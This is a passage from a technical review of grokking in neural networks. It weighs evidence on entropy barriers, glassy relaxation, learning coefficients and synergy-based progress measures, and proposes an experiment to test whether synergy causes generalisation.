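Nobody appears to have done either test. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, an October 2026 review of the field, listed only the finite-size studies of grokking by Wang and by Bi and colleagues, and neither measured synergy. The computing time is manageable. Bi and colleagues needed 2–4 hours on A100 processors for each set of 50 networks, so repeating their first sweep for addition would take roughly 260–520 hours, plus the time to calculate O-information.

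## Whether an entropy barrier separates memorising from generalising

Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the change they measured is a first-order transition. In a first-order transition, two states compete, usually with a barrier between them. Some researchers have therefore looked for a barrier between memorising and generalising solutions, or tried to predict one from theory.

### Entropy as a count of weight settings

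In this work, entropy describes the weights instead of the neurons' activity. It is the logarithm of how many weight settings give a certain result:

S(L, A) = ln g(L, A),

where g counts the settings with training loss L and test accuracy A. For ordinary weights, which vary continuously, g is a volume. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use weights that can only be 1 or −1, so a network with N of them has exactly 2ᴺ settings. They compare the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data with the accuracy that ordinary training reaches.

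Suppose random noise keeps nudging the weights until each setting occurs with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where the temperature T is the strength of the noise. A kind of solution can then be likely because its loss is low or because it has many settings. All g settings of one kind together have a probability proportional to e^(−F/T), where

F = L − TS

is the free energy. The most likely kind of solution has the lowest free energy.

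For example, suppose that at the same low loss there are e¹⁰⁰ memorising settings and e¹²⁰ generalising ones. In the long run, the network would spend about 500 million times as long generalising as memorising. How quickly it starts generalising depends on the settings in between. If there are only e⁹⁰ of those, they form an entropy barrier, because they are 22,000 times rarer than memorising settings and the network will usually wander for a long time before it finds one. If there are e¹¹⁰, the number of settings increases at every stage and there is no barrier. The settings in between can also form a barrier by having higher loss.

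In a first-order transition, changing the control parameter makes one state's free energy drop below the other's. The barrier between them remains, so a system can stay in the old state for a long time, as very pure water can stay liquid at −5 °C. The typical time to cross a barrier of height B at temperature T grows as e^(B/T).

### An exact transition without a barrier

The simplest model of Žunkovič and Ilievski has a single adjustable number. Points lie on a line, with one class to the right of ε and the other to the left of −ε, and get exponentially rarer further out. The classifier is a threshold b, which training moves towards a resting point near the middle. If that point is 0 and there is no weight decay,

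b(t) = b(0) e^(−t).

The training error reaches zero when b passes the nearest training point. The test error reaches zero only when b passes ε and enters the empty gap between the classes. If ε = 0.01, the nearest training point is at 0.11 and b starts at 1, the training error reaches zero at time 2.2 and the test error at time 4.6.

Just before the test error vanishes, it is proportional to the time remaining, so the critical exponent is 1. In the second model, each class fills a ball in D dimensions and the exponent is (D + 1)/2. With D = 5, the exponent is 3, so halving the remaining time divides the error by eight.

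The control parameter in both models is training time. The transition is sharp because the test error is an average over infinitely many possible data points whose distribution has a hard edge. Žunkovič and Ilievski connect this to larger systems by considering rules in which each output depends only on nearby inputs. In the limit of infinitely long inputs, learning such a rule reduces to a classification problem of the same kind. They call the transition second-order, meaning continuous. The training loss is shaped like a single bowl, so the classifier moves downhill throughout training and has no barrier to cross.

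These models describe the last step to zero error better than a long plateau near chance. With ten training points per class, the one-dimensional model has an average test error of about 5% when its training error reaches zero. The order of the transition also depends on how the network represents its input. In experiments on a cellular automaton, where each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, the error dropped abruptly by a quarter when the features encoded those neighbours exactly, but fell continuously with random features. The measured exponents were below 1, while (D + 1)/2 is always at least 1. The theory does allow lower exponents if many data points lie close to the edge.

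### Competing states in a mean-field theory

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) predict competing states. They train networks with weight decay and added noise until the statistics of the weights stop changing, so their theory describes the equilibrium for each choice of settings, not how the networks reach it.

In their first model, the network has to learn

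y = z + c(z³ − 3z),

where z is the input's component along a hidden direction. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. With d inputs, its probability has the form

p(Φ) ∝ e^(−d s(Φ)),

where s doesn't grow with d. The control parameter combines several settings:

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN).

Here n is the number of training examples, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise strength and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. Doubling the data or halving σ² quadruples u.

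When u is small, s has one minimum, at Φ = 0. At u ≈ 30.2 (for c = −0.3), two more minima, near Φ = ±1, become as low as the first. Some neurons then specialise in the hidden direction while the rest stay near zero, much as droplets form in a vapour. This is a first-order transition. The result is exact in a limit where d, N and n all grow at related rates. The barrier between the minima grows with d. For d = 150, if s were 0.1 higher at the top of the barrier than at the bottom, neurons at the top would be e¹⁵ (about 3 million) times rarer.

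The prediction agrees well with experiment. For n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σₐ² = 8/700, u reaches 30.2 at σ² = 0.18, which is about where the trained networks began to learn the cubic part of the target. The change also became sharper as Rubin and colleagues enlarged the networks.

The second model learns modular addition with neurons that square their input. For p = 401, the theory predicts that specialised neurons appear at σ² ≈ 0.227 and have replaced all the others at σ² ≈ 0.175. The error falls by about 30% between these values, so the network's output can improve gradually even though individual neurons switch between separate states.

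Neither calculation includes the delay that defines grokking. In the theory of modular addition, all p² sums are training data. More generally, the approximation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the same changes in features occur with finite datasets, where a gap does exist. Their theory is strong evidence that neurons can acquire useful features through a first-order transition as data or noise varies, but weaker evidence that a barrier delays a network during training.

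### A map of the solution space

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier by estimating S for every combination of training loss and test accuracy. Generalising solutions could be far too rare to find by drawing weights at random, so they adapted a method from physics called Wang–Landau sampling:

1. Start with a rough estimate of S.
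2. Let the weights move under random noise and a force that pushes them from combinations with a high estimated S towards ones with a low estimated S.
3. Raise the estimate slightly at each combination the network visits.
4. Repeat, eventually with smaller and smaller increases, until the estimate stops changing.

Common combinations need a larger estimate to keep the network away from them, so the final estimate shows how common each one is. This procedure differs from training because the force depends on the test answers as well as the training answers.

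The experiments trained a one-layer transformer on three tasks mod 67, using half of the 4,489 input pairs for training. The network groks x + y, groks x² + y after a longer delay, and never learns x³ + xy² + y. The maps for the first two tasks took 140 million updates in total, or roughly 14,000 GPU-hours.

Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier for the two tasks the network learns. During ordinary training, the loss first fell while test accuracy stayed low, then accuracy rose at low loss. In this second stage, entropy didn't dip and the loss didn't have to rise. The most common test accuracy at each loss also changed continuously, whereas in a first-order transition it would jump. At low loss, the most common solutions generalised far better than the ones training had reached. For the third task, even the most common solutions got only about 20% of the test answers right.

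Zhang and colleagues compare memorisation to making glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules freeze in a disordered state before they can form a crystal, and that state then relaxes very slowly. Similarly, training reduces the loss so fast that the network ends up in an uncommon, memorising state. The gradients there are tiny, so the network moves slowly towards the more common generalising states, even without a barrier.

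To test this, they held the overall size of the weights at 30. Grokking largely disappeared, and training stayed close to the most common solutions at each loss. They also built an optimiser, WanD, to find common solutions using only the training loss. With WanD, the network generalised in about 2,000 steps with hardly any delay, while the overall size of the weights grew to about 175. Small weights are therefore not necessary for generalisation, contrary to the simplest reading of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's account.

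The maps are good evidence against a large barrier in these networks, but Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they say they overturn the first-order account. Rubin and colleagues' minima describe the weights of single neurons as data or noise varies, not how common each test accuracy is. A continuous curve at a single value of p can't rule out a first-order transition either.

A map with only two coordinates can also hide a barrier. If two valleys joined only by a narrow pass both contain land at every altitude, a count of land by altitude shows no gap, even though walkers would rarely cross between them. Similarly, many of the settings with 50% test accuracy may be hard to reach from a memorising network. The main maps also placed no fixed limit on the size of the weights, so the total volume is infinite and the estimates could depend on how far the sampler travelled.

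### Swapping weights during the plateau

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, tested the glass comparison during training. They trained the same type of transformer on x² + y mod 67 and measured how far its weights moved over 20 passes through the training set. That distance fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 by pass 10,000. After memorisation, the weights moved in nearly a straight line.

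Chan and colleagues also copied networks at different points in training and gave each copy its own tiny random nudges. Copies made at the start drifted apart, stayed about the same distance apart during the plateau, and separated further around the time they generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes remained almost identical for much longer. The researchers interpret this as ageing, a typical property of glass, whose response to a disturbance depends on how long ago it formed.

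Physicists speed up simulations of glass by swapping particles, so the researchers tried swapping weights. Whenever a layer's path became too straight, they swapped random pairs of weights within it. The number of pairs was about 1% of the number of weights in the layer. They cancelled the swap if it raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. Networks with swapping generalised after about 650 passes, compared with about 3,000 for standard training with weight decay. Adding a lot of random noise had a similar effect.

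A swap doesn't change the overall size of the weights, so the swaps themselves can't speed up generalisation by shrinking the weights. But the limit on the loss is so loose that a swap can erase most of what the network has memorised, so swapping may work partly by restarting training from a better place. Faster generalisation with more noise also fits several theories, because noise helps a system both cross barriers and explore flat regions.

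One would expect the straight path and the similar copies from a slow drift down a smooth slope, whether or not the system is glassy. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that such a slope is enough to cause a long delay before generalisation in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay whose training loss has a single minimum.

### The local learning coefficient

The maps of Zhang and colleagues count solutions across the whole space of weights. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, instead compare basins, which are regions of low loss around particular solutions. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of a basin where the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

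V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It measures how degenerate the loss surface is around the solution. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region with a loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. A lower λ means that more combinations of weights are nearly as good as the best one.

Singular learning theory uses λ to calculate how plausible each basin is after n training examples. The free energy of a basin is approximately

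Fₙ = nLₙ + λ ln n,

where Lₙ is the average training loss at its best point. The second term is an entropy term. With n examples, the data can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so the volume that fits them is roughly V(1/n) = n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ ln n.

If two basins fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is favoured. With n = 1,000 examples and a difference of 10 in λ, the factor is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. If the more complex basin fits better, the preference can switch as data accumulates, which is a first-order transition in the amount of data. For example, if its loss is 0.01 lower per example and its λ is 10 higher, the simpler basin is favoured up to about 9,100 examples and the more complex one beyond that.

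During grokking, however, n doesn't change, and both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly. The formula shows which basin is preferable but doesn't include training time, so Cullen and colleagues use λ only to rank the basins and leave the timing to be explained by the dynamics of optimisation. They changed the paper's title accordingly. The earlier title described grokking as a phase transition and the current one refers to basin selection, though the conclusion still uses the term "phase transition".

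Their formulas do not establish the ranking they propose, in which generalising solutions have the lower λ. For modular addition with K hidden neurons that square their input, they derive

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

for a generalising solution, and a value between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for a memorising one. In their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives about 80,900 for generalising and between 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising, which is the opposite order. The comparison is not quite fair, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer's weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. A trained network could also use only some of its neurons, which would lower the first number. But in the experiments the final λ grew in proportion to K, which suggests that wider networks do not leave the extra neurons idle.

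Estimates of λ during training, which use only the training data, are the better evidence for the ranking. Averaged over 100 random seeds, λ rose to a peak during the delay and then declined, while accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. This fits a move from a more complex basin to a simpler one, but it doesn't show whether the network crossed a barrier on the way.

### Free energy and the length of the delay

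In chemistry, the Arrhenius law relates the speed of a reaction to the height of the energy barrier that molecules have to cross. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a version of it for grokking:

waiting time ∝ e^(βΔF),

where ΔF is the change in free energy between memorising and generalising, and β is a constant that depends on the training settings. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition mod 53, using 40% of the sums, and 168 of them grokked. A plot of the logarithm of the waiting time against ΔF had a downward slope, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak.

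The direction of the slope is hard to interpret because the paper's signs conflict. The paper defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one, so ΔF should be positive when free energy falls, but the paper describes it as negative. If β is positive, the formula also predicts an upward slope. A second experiment, on 60 tiny networks known as toy models of superposition, gave an upward slope with one method of detecting transitions and a downward slope with another. Lakkapragada calls that experiment inconclusive.

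Even a clearer result would not have tested the Arrhenius law, which depends on the height of the barrier. The difference in free energy between the two ends doesn't determine that height, just as the altitudes of two towns don't determine the height of the pass between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

### Waiting times across seeds

These accounts can all explain a sudden rise in test accuracy, but they predict different waiting times when an experimenter repeats a run with different random seeds.

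If a network has to cross one barrier with the help of noise, its chance of crossing is about the same at every step. The share of runs still waiting after time t is then

P(t) = e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average wait. The spread is as large as the average, with the slowest 5% of runs taking at least 58 times as long as the fastest 5%. A run that has already waited for a long time is no closer to generalising. The crossing itself can be quick, so individual curves would be steep even though their average was gradual. If hundreds of neurons each had to cross a separate barrier, as Rubin and colleagues' theory might suggest, much of this randomness would average out.

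Under slow drift, the waiting times should be much more similar. In Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's formula, the wait is ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. If the starting size w₀ is four times the critical size w_c, changing w₀ by 5% changes the wait by only about 4%. In Žunkovič and Ilievski's solvable ball model, some starting weights lead to a fast route with varying waits, while all the others have the same, longer wait.

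An equilibrium preference for generalising solutions, as in the ranking by λ, predicts only what share of networks will generalise if training continues for long enough, not how long they will take. Glassy relaxation probably implies a broad, long-tailed distribution of waiting times, but Zhang and colleagues do not derive one.

| Account | Waiting times across seeds | Copies made during the plateau |
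|---|---|---|
| Crossing one barrier | Spread as large as the average | Generalise at unrelated times |
| Slow drift | Similar, and set by weight decay and initial weights | Generalise at about the same time |
| Glassy relaxation | Probably broad, with a long tail | Separate more slowly the later they are made |
| Equilibrium preference alone | No prediction | No prediction |

The existing evidence favours drift or glassy relaxation over a single random crossing. Zhang and colleagues and Clauw and colleagues both saw grokking in full-batch training, which has no randomness after the data and initial weights are chosen. There is therefore no noise to push a network over a barrier, although large training steps could still carry it over a low one. The copies that Chan and colleagues made during the plateau also stayed close together, although the nudges were very small. Barak and colleagues'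 parity runs had no early successes, which also counts against a constant chance of crossing.

None of these studies compared the full distribution of waiting times on modular addition with the predictions. Lakkapragada plotted a histogram of the 168 observed waits but left out the 332 runs that had not grokked. Some of those runs might have generalised later, so they could include the longest waits, which would best distinguish a long tail from a narrow cluster.

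## Whether the measures predict or cause generalisation

### Three claims and the evidence they need

Papers on progress measures claim, in increasing order of strength, that a measure changes at the same time as test accuracy, that it changes beforehand, or that it tracks something that produces generalisation. A measure that changes beforehand is a useful warning only if it works for individual runs, because the wait before generalisation varies between seeds.

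A few curves from networks that grok are enough to show that two quantities change together. To show that a measure predicts generalisation, researchers should fix a rule for raising an alarm, apply it to many runs, and report how early the alarm comes and how often it is raised in runs that never generalise. Without the false-alarm rate, a rule that always raises an alarm at step 100 would look excellent, since it would catch every network that groks and give plenty of warning. To show that the property it measures causes generalisation, they have to change that property and compare the result with runs in which they changed something else by a similar amount.

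Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets the strictest standards for prediction. Howe caps the false-alarm rate at 5%, chooses thresholds on one set of runs and tests them on another, and requires at least five non-generalising runs in each set. With only five such runs, a rule that gives no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 non-generalising runs without a false alarm.

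Howe also shows why a strong correlation is not enough. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, an attention head that looks at the previous token formed before the model learned to continue repeated sequences. The times at which the head and the ability appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the head gave a median warning of 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so in practice it detected the change as it happened. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for another reason. In ten runs that could not learn the ability, the head still formed, giving a false alarm each time.

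For grokking, Howe tested several measures on 466 runs. In ordinary runs on handwritten digits, the size of the weights gave early warning, but its median warning was zero when Howe fixed this size or otherwise changed the training. On arithmetic tasks, no measure met the 5% limit, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before their jump. Another measure initially gave 34,200 steps of warning but failed a second test on new runs. It had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had altered.

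### The early synergy peak

Clauw and colleagues saw an early synergy peak at the three settings that led to generalisation and not at the four that did not. A random choice of three settings from the seven would have a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) of matching this result. The match would be mildly encouraging if the researchers had defined a peak in advance, but they give no numerical definition and knew the outcomes when they compared the curves. The 35 networks (five per setting) are not independent evidence, because networks with the same settings tend to have the same outcome. The paper does not report how long before generalisation the peaks appeared. Four settings without a false alarm are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%.

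A bigger problem is that the settings already predict the outcome. Anyone who knows that a weight decay of 50 prevents generalisation can predict failure without measuring synergy. The synergy peak could reflect the settings, much as Howe's failed measure reflected the alterations. A better test would use one setting where only some seeds generalise, or where the delay varies widely, and check whether the peak predicts whether and when each network generalises. The rule would also have to specify which peak counts, since at a weight decay of 0.1 synergy rises twice before test accuracy does.

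### Other predictors

Before the synergy study, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar signal in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, based on oscillations in the training loss. They removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps and measured the variance of what remained. Across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the pattern of this variance resembled that of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. Their evidence is this visual resemblance, so it has the same weakness as the synergy peak, because the learning rate and weight decay vary along with the signal. They also counted any generalisation as grokking, even without a long delay.

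Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, derived two information-theoretic measures from a network's responses to inputs with added random noise. They built a matrix of similarities between the responses and calculated an entropy from its eigenvalues. They combined the matrices for the first layer and the output to get a form of mutual information. On handwritten digits and modular addition, both measures changed sharply when test accuracy rose, so they tracked grokking but did not predict it.

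Tan and Huang compared their entropy measures with and without noise. They hypothesised that a network will grok if the difference is very small, or falls sharply, before training accuracy reaches 100%. The rule is easy to satisfy because either pattern counts, and they report no false-alarm rate. They also found that training with noisy inputs made networks generalise sooner. This is some evidence that robustness to noise helps, but it isn't evidence that their entropy measures capture why.

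Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, provides actual lead times. ILDR stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio:

ILDR = average squared distance between class means / average squared distance of examples from their own class mean.

Golwala calculates the measure from the last hidden layer's responses to unseen inputs and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication mod 97, the alarm came 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. An alarm based on a 25% drop in the size of the weights came 450 steps after test accuracy reached that level.

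The alarm does contain information about when individual runs generalise. The eight networks generalised at step 5,100 on average, and always guessing that step would give a typical error of about 470 steps. Guessing that each network generalises 950 steps after its alarm reduces the typical error to 250 steps, although the 950 was estimated from the same eight runs.

Some of the lead exists only because Golwala doesn't count a network as having grokked until it reaches 95% accuracy. In a separate test of five networks, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 32–37% in three, 99% in another and still 7% in the fifth. Calculating ILDR also requires labelled examples from outside the training set, so an experimenter who can calculate it can also watch test accuracy begin to climb.

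The rule can fail when generalisation comes early. With 40% of the table used for training, the network generalised at step 3,000, when the rule takes its baseline, and the alarm came 500 steps late. Golwala reports no false-alarm rate for networks that never generalise.

Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm fired, using three seeds for each change:

| Change at the alarm | Average step at which test accuracy passed 95% |
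|---|---|
| None | 5,567 |
| Learning rate × 5 | 4,900 |
| Weight decay × 3 | 5,000 |
| Both | 5,000 |
| Weight decay ÷ 10 | 16,267 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | One network at 14,000; two not by 20,000 |

Golwala takes these results as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition underlying generalisation. But the experiment changed the learning rate and weight decay, which are both known to affect the delay, and not ILDR itself. With the settings left alone, the three networks generalised an average of 900 steps after the alarm. If the remaining wait is inversely proportional to weight decay, as in the formula of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, cutting weight decay tenfold should extend it to 9,000 steps. The observed average was 11,600, so weight decay could explain most of the effect. Golwala writes that the settings returned to normal after 500 steps, but such a long delay suggests that the lower weight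 decay stayed in force. Making the same changes well before the alarm would show whether the alarm's timing matters.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report lead times and false alarms together. They track the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. Over each short stretch of training, they fit a linear model of how the distribution of these probabilities changes. An alarm means that the model fits much worse than usual for that run. They tested the method on five networks that grokked and 12 that did not:

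| Alarm rule | Grokking networks caught | False alarms | Median lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Error above 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Error above 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

Under the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose, only four of the ten alarms were correct. The uncertainty range for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps, and on another set of seeds the rule detected none of the networks that grokked. These results look worse than Golwala's partly because Wang and colleagues included networks that did not grok. They present the method as a way to find periods worth inspecting and make no claim about causation.

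*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also from 2026, adds another control by comparing the path of the weights with random walks whose steps have the same lengths. A pattern that also appears in the random walks can't be a sign of learning.

### An objection to progress measures in general

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing measures, including those of Clauw and colleagues, describe the region of small weights that a network reaches under weight decay. Finding a property in networks in this region doesn't show that they need it to generalise.

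Their own theory is that weight decay spreads the network's representations of the numbers (its embeddings) out evenly. Whether this helps on unseen sums depends on which sums are in the training set. To test this, they removed a square block from the table of sums mod 97, so that the network never trained on pairs in which both numbers were small. They trained it on 30% of the remaining sums and tested it on everything else, including the block. When the block covered the numbers from 0 to 30, test accuracy still reached 99%, but when it covered 0 to 60, accuracy never exceeded 57%. The larger block makes up about 48% of the test set, so a network that got only the sums outside it right would score about 52%.

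Even embeddings are therefore not sufficient for full generalisation. The researchers explain this by saying that an unseen sum must be close in the table to training sums with suitable answers. This explanation is less convincing than the result, because the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols and has to learn any notion of closeness.

Gu and colleagues also propose a simpler progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It followed test loss closely for four values of p. But in transformers with more layers, it kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down, so this measure can also improve without a matching improvement in generalisation. The objection does not refute the synergy account, but it means that even a perfect match between synergy and test accuracy would not show whether one causes the other.

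### Blocking neural collapse and flatness

Researchers can test whether a network needs a property by preventing it from developing. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did this for neural collapse and relative flatness, which both usually accompany generalisation. Sakamoto and Sato's theory links neural collapse to compression. Han, Adilova and colleagues measured it by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class means, which is roughly the inverse of ILDR but on training data. Relative flatness is how little the loss changes when the last layer's weights change, corrected for the size of the weights.

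They first tracked both properties in transformers learning modular arithmetic. The representations began to collapse while the networks were still memorising, then collapsed sharply when test accuracy rose. Flatness improved sharply only around the start of generalisation. Judging by these curves alone, both properties could be causes of generalisation.

The experiments that blocked them used other tasks. To prevent collapse, Han and colleagues changed the training loss of an image classifier to reward spread within classes. The spread grew throughout training, but accuracy on new images (around 78%) and flatness were about the same as in ordinary training. Neural collapse was therefore not necessary for this network to generalise.

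Low within-class variance can guarantee good generalisation, as in Sakamoto and Sato's theory, but it isn't necessary. For example, suppose two class means are 2 units apart and each class has a variance of 0.01 along the line between them. The variance divided by the squared distance is 0.0025. Adding a variance of 100 in a perpendicular direction raises this ratio to about 25, but a boundary halfway between the means still separates the classes equally well.

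To prevent flatness, the researchers rewarded sharp solutions instead. Accuracy on the same kind of images stayed near 60%. When they removed the reward after 200 passes through the training set and used standard regularisation, accuracy recovered to the usual level and measured sharpness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. On a harder set of images, accuracy was 38% with the reward throughout training and 43% at best without it. They found similar delays with two language models.

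These results support a role for flatness, but "necessary" is too strong. Sharp networks still generalised, though less well, reaching 60% accuracy on ten classes where guessing would give 10%. The intervention was also confounded, because the formula for sharpness includes the uncertainty of the network's predictions. Rewarding sharpness therefore also rewards uncertain answers, which conflicts with learning the task. Han and colleagues discuss this conflict and call flatness "potentially necessary" in places. They did not block either property in modular arithmetic, where delayed generalisation could have a different cause.

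The collapse experiment still matters for every measure in this field, because it shows that a quantity can change in step with test error, and even start to change earlier, even if the network can generalise without that change. Synergy has not passed a comparable test.

### Synergy in trained language models

The best evidence that synergy matters to a network's performance comes from much larger models. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads in several language models:

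1. They gave each model prompts from six categories, such as grammar correction and basic arithmetic, and had it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector. This gives one number per head per token.
3. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much the pair's current values reveal about its next values. They counted only the synergy and redundancy that persist from one token to the next.
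4. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and took the difference between the two ranks.

Interactions between heads were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late layers. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and also in a DeepSeek model, for which the researchers measured experts (sub-networks that the model switches between) instead of heads.

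They also followed the pattern through the training of Pythia-1B, a language model with saved checkpoints. At the earliest checkpoints the arrangement looked random, and the synergistic middle emerged gradually. This is the closest evidence on how synergy develops during the pretraining of a language model, and the change doesn't look sudden. But it covers only one model, and the curves show rescaled ranks, so they can't show how much synergy there was or whether the total jumped. The researchers also did not compare the timing with when any particular ability appeared.

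To test whether the synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads in order of rank. This changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

However, synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so damaging them might do more harm because of where they are. Choosing random heads from the same layers would be a better control. Removing a head removes everything it does, not just its synergy.

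The researchers then trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the more synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above a random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation while supervised training encourages memorisation. That would fit the synergy account of grokking, but the two training methods differ in many other ways.

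Riedl and Rosas point out that the method measures synergy only between pairs of heads. Descriptions of the method also differ in how they define redundancy. The language-model paper uses Williams and Beer's definition, whereas Riedl and Rosas report that it uses the smaller of the two mutual informations. In the example of the coloured light, switching between these definitions doubled the synergy.

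The removal and fine-tuning experiments used already trained models, so they support the idea that synergistic components are important to a capable model, but not that a rise in synergy triggers generalisation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not change synergy during pretraining, and they leave open whether changing it would speed up learning.

### Changing synergy during the plateau

Nobody appears to have raised or suppressed synergy in a memorising network and measured when it generalises. Clauw and colleagues propose a version of this experiment, called synergistic dropout, which would switch off synergistic groups of neurons during training. But this would also leave fewer neurons active and may reduce the total size of the weights in use, and either change could itself affect when the network generalises.

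A cleaner experiment would change the synergy and hold those two quantities fixed:

1. Train a network until it has memorised the training sums, then make four copies.
2. Leave one copy alone. In two others, add a term to the training loss that pushes O-information down (more synergy) or up (less synergy).
3. In the fourth copy, change the total dependence between neurons by a similar amount while keeping O-information constant. This tests whether any disturbance of the correlations has the same effect.
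4. After every step, rescale the weights of each altered copy to match the total size in the untouched one. Keep the number of active neurons equal as well, for example by switching off the least active ones in any copy that has too many.
5. Check that training accuracy stays at 100%, and compare the times at which the copies generalise.

The rescaling would not undo the change in synergy. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by the same positive number multiplies every hidden activation by that number, which leaves their correlations unchanged. O-information calculated from ordinary correlations is a smooth function of the activations, so training can raise or lower it. This would require removing the ranking step from the copula estimate, because ranks change in jumps.

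If synergy helps cause generalisation, the copy with less synergy should generalise later than both the untouched copy and the fourth copy. If synergy is a by-product, suppressing it should make little difference. If raising synergy failed to speed up generalisation, the result would be harder to interpret, because the added synergy might be unrelated to the answer.

The experiment would need few networks. Generalisation times in Golwala's eight runs had a standard deviation of about 500 steps. With a similar spread, 16 networks per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 500-step change in the average. Comparing copies of the same network should reduce the number needed, because the copies share starting weights and history up to the intervention.
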